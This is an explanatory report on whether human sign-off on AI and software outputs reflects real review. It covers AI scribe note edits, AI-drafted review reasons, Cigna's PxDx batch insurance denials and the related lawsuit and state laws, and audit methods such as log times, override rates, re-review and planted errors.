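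Some physicians evidently did not read what they signed. When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they leave a row of question marks and a blank for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found such marks in 16 of the signed notes, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Because the marks are so easy to see, one left in a signed note is strong evidence that nobody read that sentence carefully. A note without marks was not necessarily read carefully, since it may never have had a blank to fill.

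The time between receiving a note and signing it is much weaker evidence of review. The median was 23 hours and 25 minutes, with a range from zero minutes to more than 146 days. A physician who signs a long note within seconds cannot have read it, but a long delay does not show that the physician spent the time reading, since they may have been seeing other patients.

### What edits to visit notes show

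Ambient scribes leave a fuller record, because software can compare the AI's draft with the signed note word by word. Someone has to act on the text to edit it, so the edit rate looks like a promising measure of review.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot in which 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. In the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied edit data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

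The physicians also rated the quality of 356 drafts. They had no concerns about 68% of them, far more than the 14.9% that physicians left unedited, so a physician who left a note unedited could still have read it carefully. But the physicians judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it. If physicians had signed the 143 unedited notes without reading them, and those notes had such errors at the same rate as the rated drafts, about eight would have contained one. If they had read the notes and left only the good ones unedited, the number would be close to zero. The study did not link ratings to edits, so it cannot show which case is closer to what happened.

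The amount of editing also varies with the setting. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections and found that clinicians deleted or added about six sentences per section. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. The emergency drafts may have contained few errors, or the doctors may have added what they knew was missing without reading the rest closely.

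Many edits correct or sharpen facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of these passages, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. One edit changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", a twice-daily dose of an epilepsy drug. Clinicians also made claims less certain, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to". The researchers did not check whether the draft or the edit was right, and they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited.

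Clinicians also edit for other reasons. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports how 30 clinicians at the same institution explained their changes. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. They had seen drafts that attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient, or included a nurse's question about somebody else's chemotherapy. But 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 mentioned professional style or ease of reading. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it.

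That edit takes knowledge and some thought, though partly about a future lawsuit. Other edits, such as turning a paragraph into bullet points, take hardly any thought about the patient. An auditor who counts changed words would score a doctor who reformats every note higher than one who finds the single wrong dose.

Edits can also make a note worse. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) searched AI drafts and final notes for 251 terms that may stigmatise patients. About 21% of the draft sections contained at least one, and the share rose after editing because clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them. A word list is a crude measure because it ignores context, but the result is a reason not to treat every human change as a correction.

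Surveys suggest doctors differ widely in how they check AI drafts. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, 41% reported correcting nearly all of the AI's documentation and 16% reported correcting 10% of it or less. These are the doctors' own estimates, and doctors who skim drafts are unlikely to know how many errors they miss.

Data on editing time can also leave out the notes an auditor would most want to see. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, the study of 14 American emergency departments, found that clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with AI but spent about as long editing. They also finished AI-assisted notes several hours earlier, though a comparison that allowed for changes over time found no significant effect. The researchers excluded notes that contained text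 but had zero seconds of editing time, because they considered the value implausible. That is a sensible way to remove faulty data from a study of efficiency, but it may also have removed notes that clinicians signed without touching.

### Missing facts and fluent sentences

The errors that reviewers most need to catch may be omissions, which leave nothing on the page to edit. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five ambient scribes in which omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors. They were also the most common error in the Davis pilot, where physicians found them in 18% of drafts.

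Omissions in an AI draft are harder to spot than false statements, as two of the pilot's examples show. One draft incorrectly stated that the patient had diabetes, which the doctor could check against what they knew and reject. Another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. No sentence in it was false, so the doctor could check every line and still miss the problem. Catching an omission means recognising what is absent, as O'Kane and colleagues put it, so the doctor had to recall the visit independently of the note. However, O'Kane and colleagues also cite research in which omissions were less likely than invented statements to cause major harm (16.7% against 44%).

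The message study gives this argument only limited support. The ketoacidosis draft erred mainly by omission, giving generic advice on stomach viruses without a warning. Fifteen physicians failed to flag it, but at least 13 also failed to flag the misspelled medicine, which was visible on the screen. Some of them may have noticed the misspelling and judged it harmless.

Omissions are especially easy to miss when the sentence still reads well. In one of the dictated notes, a physician had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back, so the signed note described a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain. Omissions that break a sentence are easier to find. In Zhou and colleagues' data, missing-word errors fell by 24% when physicians reviewed the notes,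 compared with 18% for errors in which words had been added.

Older speech recognition often made obvious mistakes, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial". Language models generate likely continuations of a text, so even their mistakes usually read smoothly. Kuhn argues that readers may scrutinize a note less if it reads as if a clinician wrote it. This seems plausible because, when people wrote every note, clear and orderly prose was some evidence that the author had taken care, and readers may still rely on that cue when software produces the prose.

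Kuhn does not test this idea, and Biro and colleagues instead say that reviewers relax because the earlier drafts were right. If so, reliable drafts would get little attention even if they were clumsily written. An experiment could separate the two explanations by putting the same errors into polished and rough versions of the same drafts. Reviewers should catch fewer errors in the polished versions if fluent writing makes them relax. If they relax because earlier drafts were reliable, the wording should make little difference, but they should catch fewer errors after a long run of correct drafts.

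The housing officer's problem is also an omission. Everything in the AI's recommendation is true, but it leaves out the holiday pay. The officer is less able than the doctor to notice this, because the doctor was at the visit and may remember the CT scan, while the officer knows only what is in the claimant's file.

### When the AI also writes the reason

Software can also draft a reviewer's written reason. Guo and colleagues interviewed one clinician who already wanted something similar for visits with trainees, "a template for the AI to fit into an attestation". None of these studies of notes and messages tested AI-written reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, so their lessons apply to review files only by analogy.

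Suppose the council buys a tool that drafts the officer's reason. The officer clicks "agree", and the tool writes: "Payroll data for March exceed declared income by 900 euros. I checked the March payslip and found no excluded payments." The officer signs it.

The first sentence describes the claim, and the tool can take it from the file. The second describes what the officer did, which the tool has no information about unless it is connected to the audit log. The second sentence is no better evidence of the officer's work than a macro, although naming the month makes it look like a personal observation.

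Case-specific detail also stops being evidence of review once a tool supplies it, because an officer can produce the same entry in a few seconds whether or not they have read the file. If the tool writes an equally detailed reason for every case, such an entry is as likely without review as with it, so its likelihood ratio falls to 1.

Even an unusual detail is no longer a sign that a person reviewed the case if the tool can read the evidence. A note such as "March payroll figure includes holiday pay, see payslip" used to suggest that a person had opened the payslip, but a tool with access to the payslip can write the same words without the officer looking at it. The reason may well be correct, and the claimant may get the money, but the file would not show that the officer reviewed the software's decision.

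Searching for copied text won't help much either. A language model can word the same reason in 40 different ways, so the files will look as though the officer considered each claim individually.

The tool also writes its reason after the officer has chosen. If the officer clicks "disagree" on the same file, the tool may produce an equally fluent reason for granting the claim. A well-argued reason is therefore not evidence that the argument led to the decision. If the tool works from the AI's recommendation, its text is not a second opinion, just as the heparin plan that one junior doctor pasted from another's note was not.

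A signed draft can still contain signs of the officer's own thought if the officer has added a fact that no tool could have found in the file, such as an employer's answer over the telephone or a note that the claimant brought in a corrected payslip that morning. But most claims can be decided from the documents, and an officer who reviews one of these properly will have no outside fact to add.

Changes to the drafted reason are another possible sign of review, provided the council keeps the draft for comparison. Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring trends in heavily edited and unedited notes as an early sign that physicians have become less vigilant. A sudden rise in unedited reasons at the council would also be worth investigating, although the tool might simply have improved. Edits would become worse evidence if managers turned the edit rate into a target. Suppose officers change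 the draft in 60% of the cases they review and 20% of those they don't, a likelihood ratio of 3. If managers then start to question every unedited draft, officers will learn to make trivial edits, such as replacing "found" with "identified", and both figures may rise to 95%. The ratio would then be 1, and an edit would no longer help show whether an officer had reviewed the case.

The council would need evidence that does not depend on the wording. For instance, it could plant known errors among the cases or have officers record a judgment before they see the AI's answer.

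There is still a good case for letting AI draft the letter explaining the decision to the claimant, who needs specific reasons in order to appeal. The tool also saves the officer up to three minutes of writing per case, which could be spent checking payslips. But a clearer letter is no evidence that the officer spent the time that way. If the council wants both the letter and a truthful record, it can let the tool explain the recommendation and have the officer write statements such as "I checked the March payslip".

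## Physician sign-off on automated insurance denials

American health insurers were combining software with a human signature long before language models could draft reasons for a denial. The software flags a claim that the insurer may have grounds to refuse, and a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, signs the denial. A doctor signs because plan documents promise, or state law requires, that a doctor will decide whether care was medically necessary. If the patient objects, the insurer can point to the signature as its record of review.

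### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to handle bills for treatment that patients have already had. Each bill has a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis, and Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each procedure necessary. The software pays the bill if the diagnosis is on the list for that procedure, and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, who can sign a denial.

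In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe that last step. Medical directors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

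That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At the housing officer's four minutes a case, the same claims would have taken 20,000 hours, which is about 60 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

A reader could not have learned any of this from the signed letters. The figures came from spreadsheets Cigna used to track how many cases each medical director handled. Cigna also sent the directors a monthly scorecard.

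Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of the letters. A blood test in 2021 had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the letter denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. The second denial is better evidence than the first that somebody looked at his file, but it does not suggest that they thought carefully about it. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

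The system also made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on each claim. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens before a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost.

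Overwork was probably not the only reason for the doctors' haste. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Another former official said the team thought the idea might fall into a legal grey zone, but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. It is unclear how many of the others had a good case. In a letter to Cigna, which ProPublica also reported, a congressional committee cited the company's Medicare Advantage plans, where patients appealed about one in five denials of requests for treatment and won about 80% of those appeals. Those were different plans and different decisions, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% can't be used to estimate how many PxDx denials were wrong. The committee asked Cigna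 for PxDx's own appeal and reversal figures, which would be more useful.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting a mischaracterisation. In a July press release, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It also said that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that less than 1% of all Cigna's claims are denied through PxDx. According to the company, the treating doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and most patients face no extra cost because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for it.

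These points are relevant to how much harm the process does, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone reviewed the claims that the software did not pay. It would be more useful to know how often a medical director looked at a mismatch and decided to pay anyway, but Cigna's list does not include that figure.

Cigna says that a doctor reviews each mismatched claim individually and that the system sends a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, an article in the trade publication Becker's. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a doctor would finish 50 claims in one minute.

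In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before they approved a denial. That list does not include the patient's medical record. The two sides may therefore disagree less about what the doctors opened than about whether looking at the codes counts as review.

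Cigna's best argument is that the medical judgment is already in the coverage policy, which specialists wrote from published research. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, and checking whether a code is among them takes no medical skill. That may well be true, but then the doctor's signature is pointless, and the insurer could say the check is clerical and drop the doctor, provided its plans and the law allowed it. Van Terheyden's case shows that the codes are not enough when someone has to judge whether a particular patient needed the test.

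Cigna compares PxDx to Medicare, which also rejects claims that lack an appropriate diagnosis code. ProPublica responds that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

### "Pushes the button"

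In July 2023, patients filed a class action against Cigna in federal court in California. They argued that Cigna's PxDx system had decided questions of medical necessity, although their health plans stated that a medical director would do so. Cigna replied that doctors had made the decisions, since the complaint itself described them using PxDx to deny claims.

On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reply in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", was contrary to the plain language of the plans, even assuming Cigna had wide discretion to interpret them. California law separately requires a licensed professional to make such denials, and he reasoned that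 doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

Cigna had asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial, so he had to treat the patients' factual allegations as true. He decided only that the patients have a case if those allegations are true. He did not find that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, or that they failed to review any. The ruling still matters for review records because, under it, a doctor's presence in the process is not enough when the plan promised that a doctor would make the decision. However, the judge was interpreting these plans and one state's law, and a court reading different wording could reach a different result.

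The patients also lost on several points. The judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. He removed three of the six named patients from the parts of the case about PxDx because certain records did not exist.

Cigna had submitted evidence on whether those three patients' claims had gone through PxDx, so the judge could look beyond the complaint on that question. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter with the services billed, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy, and that no such letters existed for these patients. The patients argued that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence of this. The judge therefore found no genuine dispute that their claims had not gone through it. One of the three, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is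 named, had claimed for an ultrasound. Cigna Healthcare says in its list of points that PxDx does not typically cover most ultrasounds.

A missing letter is strong evidence that a claim did not go through PxDx only if Cigna sends the letters reliably. Suppose that 99% of PxDx denials produce a letter and no other denials do. A missing letter is then 100 times as likely if the claim did not go through PxDx as if it did. If only half of PxDx denials produce a letter, a missing letter is only twice as likely. Cigna, which keeps the letters, also supplied the evidence that it sends them reliably, and the patients had little chance to test that evidence at that stage.

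According to the complaint, another patient, Randall Rentsch, received a denial letter in 2016 indicating that PxDx had processed his claim, but he learned what that meant only from ProPublica's article in 2023. The judge held that two of his legal claims were too late because of the letter. He let a third proceed because receiving the letter was not the same as actually knowing about the alleged breach. Cigna has since denied sending the letter.

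By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case, and only two plaintiffs remained, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a filing by both sides. The two sides proposed that the patients file their request to represent a wider class by 29 October 2026, with further briefs until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, shares documents and witnesses with this one. A judgment on the facts in either case could settle what the medical directors had on their screens and for how long.

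### What state laws require

Several states have since written or tightened rules on who may deny care. The EU and UK rules apply to many kinds of automated decisions, but these state laws apply only to an insurer's refusal to cover care as medically unnecessary. Some apply to bills for past treatment, which PxDx handles, while others apply only to prior authorization, which is an insurer's approval before treatment.

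California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) took effect in January 2025. It bars insurers from denying, delaying or changing care based solely on an AI algorithm, and requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to review and decide each question of medical necessity (Brown and Grimm, 2025, in *Healthcare AI 2025*). Cigna's objection that PxDx is not AI would probably not help it much under this law, because the California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), also applies the rules to algorithms and other software. The law also appears to cover reviews after treatment, according to the law firm Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

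The Arizona Legislature's *Denial of claims; review of claims*, in force since 1 July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial of a provider's claim on grounds of medical necessity. It does not mention AI, but the director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and cannot base the denial solely on a recommendation from another person or a piece of software. The rule describes deliberation more directly than the other laws do and plainly covers bills for past treatment, but it does not require the director to write anything down.

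Washington's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) has applied to prior authorization since 11 June 2026. Only a licensed physician or other health professional may deny a request as medically unnecessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. AI may not be the sole means of denying a request. The denial notice must list the credentials and specialities of whoever had "clinical oversight" of the decision, but the law does not require that person's signature.

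The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) lets AI do the initial review of prior authorization requests but not serve as the sole basis for a denial. From 1 January 2027, a reviewer in the same or a similar speciality as the treating provider must make the decision and sign a statement of the specific reasons. The insurer must also supply an attestation of the reviewer's training and expertise, but not of what the reviewer did in the case. Appeals are the only stage at which the law explicitly requires consideration of the patient's relevant medical records.

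Colorado is the only one of the five to require audit logs. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), due to take effect on 1 January 2027, bars insurers from denying care solely on an AI system's output without "human review and approval" by a competent professional. The AI system must produce and retain audit logs that demonstrate compliance. Insurers must also tell regulators how their human oversight works, including whether a person has to approve denials.

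Colorado's provisions are less clear about whether logs must show what the reviewer did. One requires logs that demonstrate compliance with the whole section, including the rule on human review. Another refers only to the duties that concern the AI system, such as using the patient's own data. An insurer could keep a detailed log of the software's output and record the doctor's part as a single approval.

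### New York's proposal

The New York State Assembly bill *A. 11048* would require a more demanding record. Each denial notice would include a signed statement giving the reviewer's name and qualifications. In it, the reviewer would attest that they have the expertise to decide and no conflict of interest, and state how long they spent evaluating the medical record or other information. They would also have to indicate whether they read the patient's medical records or a prepared summary. The bill would take effect 60 days after becoming law.

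Every such notice would include the signed statement, whether or not the insurer used AI. If the insurer's process started with an AI-based algorithm, the reviewer would also have to open the individual clinical records and document the review before issuing a denial. Insurers would report review times to the state's financial regulator.

Under the bill, an insurer could lose its licence for a violation or pay a fine of up to $5,000, or $10,000 if the violation was wilful. The bill caps an insurer's fines at $500,000 a year, about a fifth of what Cigna expected to save each year by adding one nerve test to PxDx. The threat of losing a licence would therefore probably matter more. Individual reviewers could also lose their licences and would face the same fines, capped at $100,000 a year.

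| Rule | Qualified person decides | Individual judgment | Signature | Reasons | Record of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Documentation of the decision process, in Brown and Grimm's summary |
| Arizona | Yes | Yes, and independent | No | No | No |
| Washington | Yes | Yes | No, only credentials | No | No |
| Iowa (from 2027) | Yes | Spelled out only for appeals | Yes | Yes | No |
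| Colorado (from 2027) | Yes | "Review and approval" | No | No | Audit logs, perhaps only of the AI system |
| New York (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Time spent, and whether the reviewer read records or a summary |

A "no" means that the provisions described here contain no such duty, though other insurance law may add one. California's "yes" for reasons comes from an older part of the same law. The patients suing Cigna read that part as requiring true and correct reasons for a denial.

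### What a 1.2-second sign-off could satisfy on paper

Suppose an insurer's doctors spend 1.2 seconds on each denial and all six rules apply. In practice, Washington's and Iowa's rules would not cover PxDx, because it deals with treatment patients have already received.

A 1.2-second sign-off would break the rules in Arizona and Washington, and very probably those in California, because nobody can consider a patient's history or exercise independent judgment in that time. But Arizona's and Washington's provisions don't require a record that would distinguish such a sign-off from a careful one, so an inspector who saw only the sign-offs would find nothing wrong. These rules are most useful to a patient or regulator who can get other evidence, such as Cigna's spreadsheets.

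Iowa requires more paperwork, but software could produce most of it. PxDx denial letters already list the service, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy, which an insurer could present as specific reasons. The attestation about the doctor's training would be true however little time the doctor spent. Only the claim that the doctor made the decision would be false, and a reader couldn't check it from the signed statement. Iowa also lets the treating provider demand a conversation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days of the denial notice, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the paperwork. Questions about the patient would be harder to answer with stock text, though the reviewer need not be the doctor who signed.

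In Colorado, a doctor's click could pass for "review and approval" if the insurer logs only the click. If the log also recorded when the doctor opened each file, it would be evidence against the insurer whenever the doctor had clicked too soon to have read the file.

New York's bill would give a hurried doctor fewer ways to file a truthful record that looks acceptable. A doctor who saw only billing codes could not honestly indicate having read the medical records or a summary of them, and would have to report about one second of review or invent a longer time. The software could fill in "four minutes" as easily as it fills in a reason, but the record would then be false, not just uninformative like an ordinary signature, and an audit log could expose it.

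Adding up the reported review times could also expose false ones. If the medical director who denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022 had reported four minutes for each, the total would have exceeded 8,000 hours, but those two months contain only 1,416.

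## Ways to test whether a review took place

Adding up review times exposes only extreme cases, such as a doctor whose reported hours would not fit into two months. To find out whether ordinary officers review ordinary claims, an organisation needs evidence that does not depend on what the officers wrote. The audit log already holds some of it. To get the rest, somebody has to look at the cases again, plant errors among them or watch the reviewers at work.

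### Review time and files opened

Case software often records how long a reviewer had a file on the screen and which documents the reviewer opened. A very short time rules out a careful review. A 750-word file takes three minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an officer who decides two seconds after opening it has not read it. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna was so damaging for the same reason. A long time proves little, because a file open for ten minutes may just have stayed on the screen during a phone call.

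The council can underestimate review times if it counts from the previous signature. Some officers may read ten files and then sign all ten, so that their signatures are seconds apart. The council should instead count from the moment an officer opens a file.

Researchers have seldom checked how well logged time matches real work. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, reviewed 102 studies based on event logs and found that only eight reported any validation of their measures.

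*Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few studies to check an audit log directly. It compared the log with screen recordings of 31 clinicians in a children's intensive care unit at Stanford. The log accurately recorded how long clinicians were signed in, but they actively used the software for only 0.75 minutes of each logged minute and left it idle for the rest.

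Trying to remove idle time from the log made the estimate less accurate. When Sinha and colleagues counted at most one minute between any two logged actions, they got a median of 10 active minutes a day, whereas the recordings showed 47. This method probably discards a lot of silent reading along with the idle time.

The recordings are also an imperfect measure. Sinha and colleagues counted time as idle only if the software ended up locking the screen, which took 5 to 15 minutes of inactivity, so a clinician who turned away for four minutes counted as active throughout. They also compared daily totals, in which errors about single cases can cancel out.

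Small errors in log times matter more when the whole review should take four minutes. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with an observer's notes from 101 clinic visits. The two records of when physicians logged in differed by a median of only 0.2 minutes, but for at least a quarter of log-ins they differed by a minute or more.

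The cut-off for idle time can determine the result. The studies in Rule and colleagues' review treated users as inactive after anything from 5 seconds to 5 minutes without a recorded action. A 5-second cut-off leaves out nearly all silent reading, while a 5-minute cut-off counts a four-minute break as active time. *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision* describes an attempt to measure activity more accurately by running image-recognition software on screen recordings. The software identified the task on the screen with 94% accuracy, but it measured active time less well when little changed on the screen, such as when a clinician was writing a note. Silent reading would presumably be even harder to measure.

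A list of opened files is less ambiguous, at least when it shows that the officer never opened the payslip. The council first has to check that the log is complete, because some software may preview a document without recording it as opened, which would make a careful officer look careless. It could have a colleague open a known set of files and then check that the log includes them all. Officers can defeat the test by opening each document and closing it without reading it, and this may become as automatic as ticking the box once they know that the council looks for unopened payslips.

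### Override rates

The share of cases in which reviewers override the AI is easy to calculate and hard to interpret. Suppose officers review 1,000 recommendations and override three:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors in 1,000 cases | Largest share of errors that three overrides can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 6% |
| 1% | 10 | 30% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 100% |

The same three overrides could come from officers who miss nearly all of the AI's errors or catch every one. The percentages in the last column also assume that every override was right. Officers who rejected three correct recommendations would have the same override rate but would have caught no errors. The override rate therefore means little unless the council has an independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

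Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman's abuser is to hurt her again, and the estimate affects how much protection she gets. Officers can change the result, but they keep it in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) attributes the same figure to the New York Times. Eticas concludes that the decision is "being left to an algorithm". That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't establish it, because if VioGén were right 95% of the time, officers who made no mistakes would also keep 95% of its results. The figure also doesn't distinguish officers who raised a woman's risk level from those who lowered it, although the consequences for her are opposite.

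The override rate can also be low when reviewers disagree with the scores. *The algorithmic state and the abdication of human judgement* argues that Spanish officials set aside their own judgment partly because of automation bias and partly because of pressure within the civil service to act defensively. An officer who lowers a woman's risk score has a lot to explain if she is then attacked, and may keep a score they think is wrong. The low rate would then be due more to the officer's lack of power than to a failure to think about the case.

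Other systems have much higher override rates. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a trial in which American judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. But it also describes sentencing research in which age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. Some of those departures may have been due to prejudice, yet they would count as oversight in an override log.

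Sweden's employment service has the most detailed figures. Its algorithm recommends whether a jobseeker should search alone or get support, such as coaching or training, and a caseworker decides. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examined 130,705 of these decisions from 2022. Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases overall, but in 9.3% when the algorithm recommended searching alone and 53.7% when it recommended support. Some of these departures may not have been decisions, because the service's data had no field for what the caseworker decided and Rambjer often had to infer it from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months.

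Overriding the algorithm more often did not improve the results. The algorithm was mediocre (68% accurate, against 57% for random classification), but only 20% of caseworkers were better at identifying people who would find work without help. Jobseekers were assigned to caseworkers roughly at random, so Rambjer could compare caseworkers who overrode often with those who seldom did. Raising the override rate from zero to the average reduced the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. After a year, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

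The Swedish caseworkers may still have been thinking about their cases. They had to give a reason for some overrides. When the reason was that the jobseeker would probably find work anyway, those jobseekers found work more often than a random group would have, by 6.8 percentage points. Rambjer suggests that caseworkers had aims besides the one the algorithm served. If so, many overrides were deliberate judgments that made the measured outcome slightly worse.

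Human changes to an algorithm's choices can also reduce disparities. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that staff using an algorithm chose families for investigation with smaller racial and economic disparities than the algorithm would have produced alone. The algorithm-only result was calculated, because no agency let the algorithm decide by itself.

A rate measured in a system's first months can be a poor guide to later years. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied an American county where child protection teams could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The score had a modest effect on their decisions, mostly in the early months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites similar research on judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions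 in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

### Similar wording and second opinions

Comparing the wording of officers' reasons, for example by matching runs of ten words, is an easy way to choose which files to open. It can't establish whether anyone reviewed those files, because even careful officers may reuse a sentence, and a tool may vary the wording for careless ones.

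A more informative test is to have a second person decide a random sample of cases afresh. That person should see the evidence but not the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision, because either could sway them. The sample should include many cases where the officer agreed with the AI. The council could do this before it sends the letters, so claimants benefit from any corrections. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research by Ho and Sherman suggesting that quality assurance and peer review inside an agency tend to work better than remedies after the fact.

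Re-review also provides an estimate of the share of the AI's errors that the officers caught, which the override rate does not measure. Suppose the officers' three overrides were all correct, and a second reviewer checks a sample of 200 of the 997 recommendations they accepted and finds eight wrong. That 4% error rate suggests about 40 uncorrected errors among the 997, so the officers caught about three errors out of 43, or 7%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true share is probably between 4% and 13%.

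This measures whether the decisions were right, not whether anyone reviewed them. In the example, an officer who accepted every recommendation unread would still agree with the second reviewer about 96% of the time. The second reviewer can also be wrong, especially where the rules leave room for judgment, so the council needs a way to settle disagreements before it counts them as errors.

The second reviewer should work from the full file. When the Swedish employment service checked case files by hand, 20% to 25% of them contained notes that the jobseeker had found work or started full-time studies, which the central register did not show. An auditor who relied on the register would have counted many successes as failures.

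Using another AI run as the second reviewer is inexpensive but risky, because both runs can give the same wrong answer. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had a language model sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into 21 topics, using eight different set-ups. All eight agreed on about three-quarters of the questions, but in 191 cases their shared answer differed from the human coders'. By that standard, about a fifth of the unanimous answers were wrong. Using the AI's confidence score to choose which answers a human checks is also risky. In Yorke's experiment, the same threshold would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers to a human, depending on the set-up.

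### Planted errors

A seeded error is a mistake that an organisation plants among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. The council could copy a closed claim, change the claimant's details, attach a recommendation that the payslip contradicts, and put the file in an officer's queue. Unlike the other tests based on results, this one does not require anyone to work out the right answer afterwards.

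Suppose officers catch 9 of 20 planted errors, or 45%. With so few cases, this is only a rough estimate of the share of such errors they catch, and the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 26% to 66%. If officers caught 90 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 38% and 52%.

If one case in 100 contains a planted error, an officer who handles 90 cases a day needs about 22 working days to receive 20 of them, and most of a working year to receive 200. Ten officers together would receive 200 in about 22 days. Planted errors are therefore much better for assessing an office than for assessing one officer.

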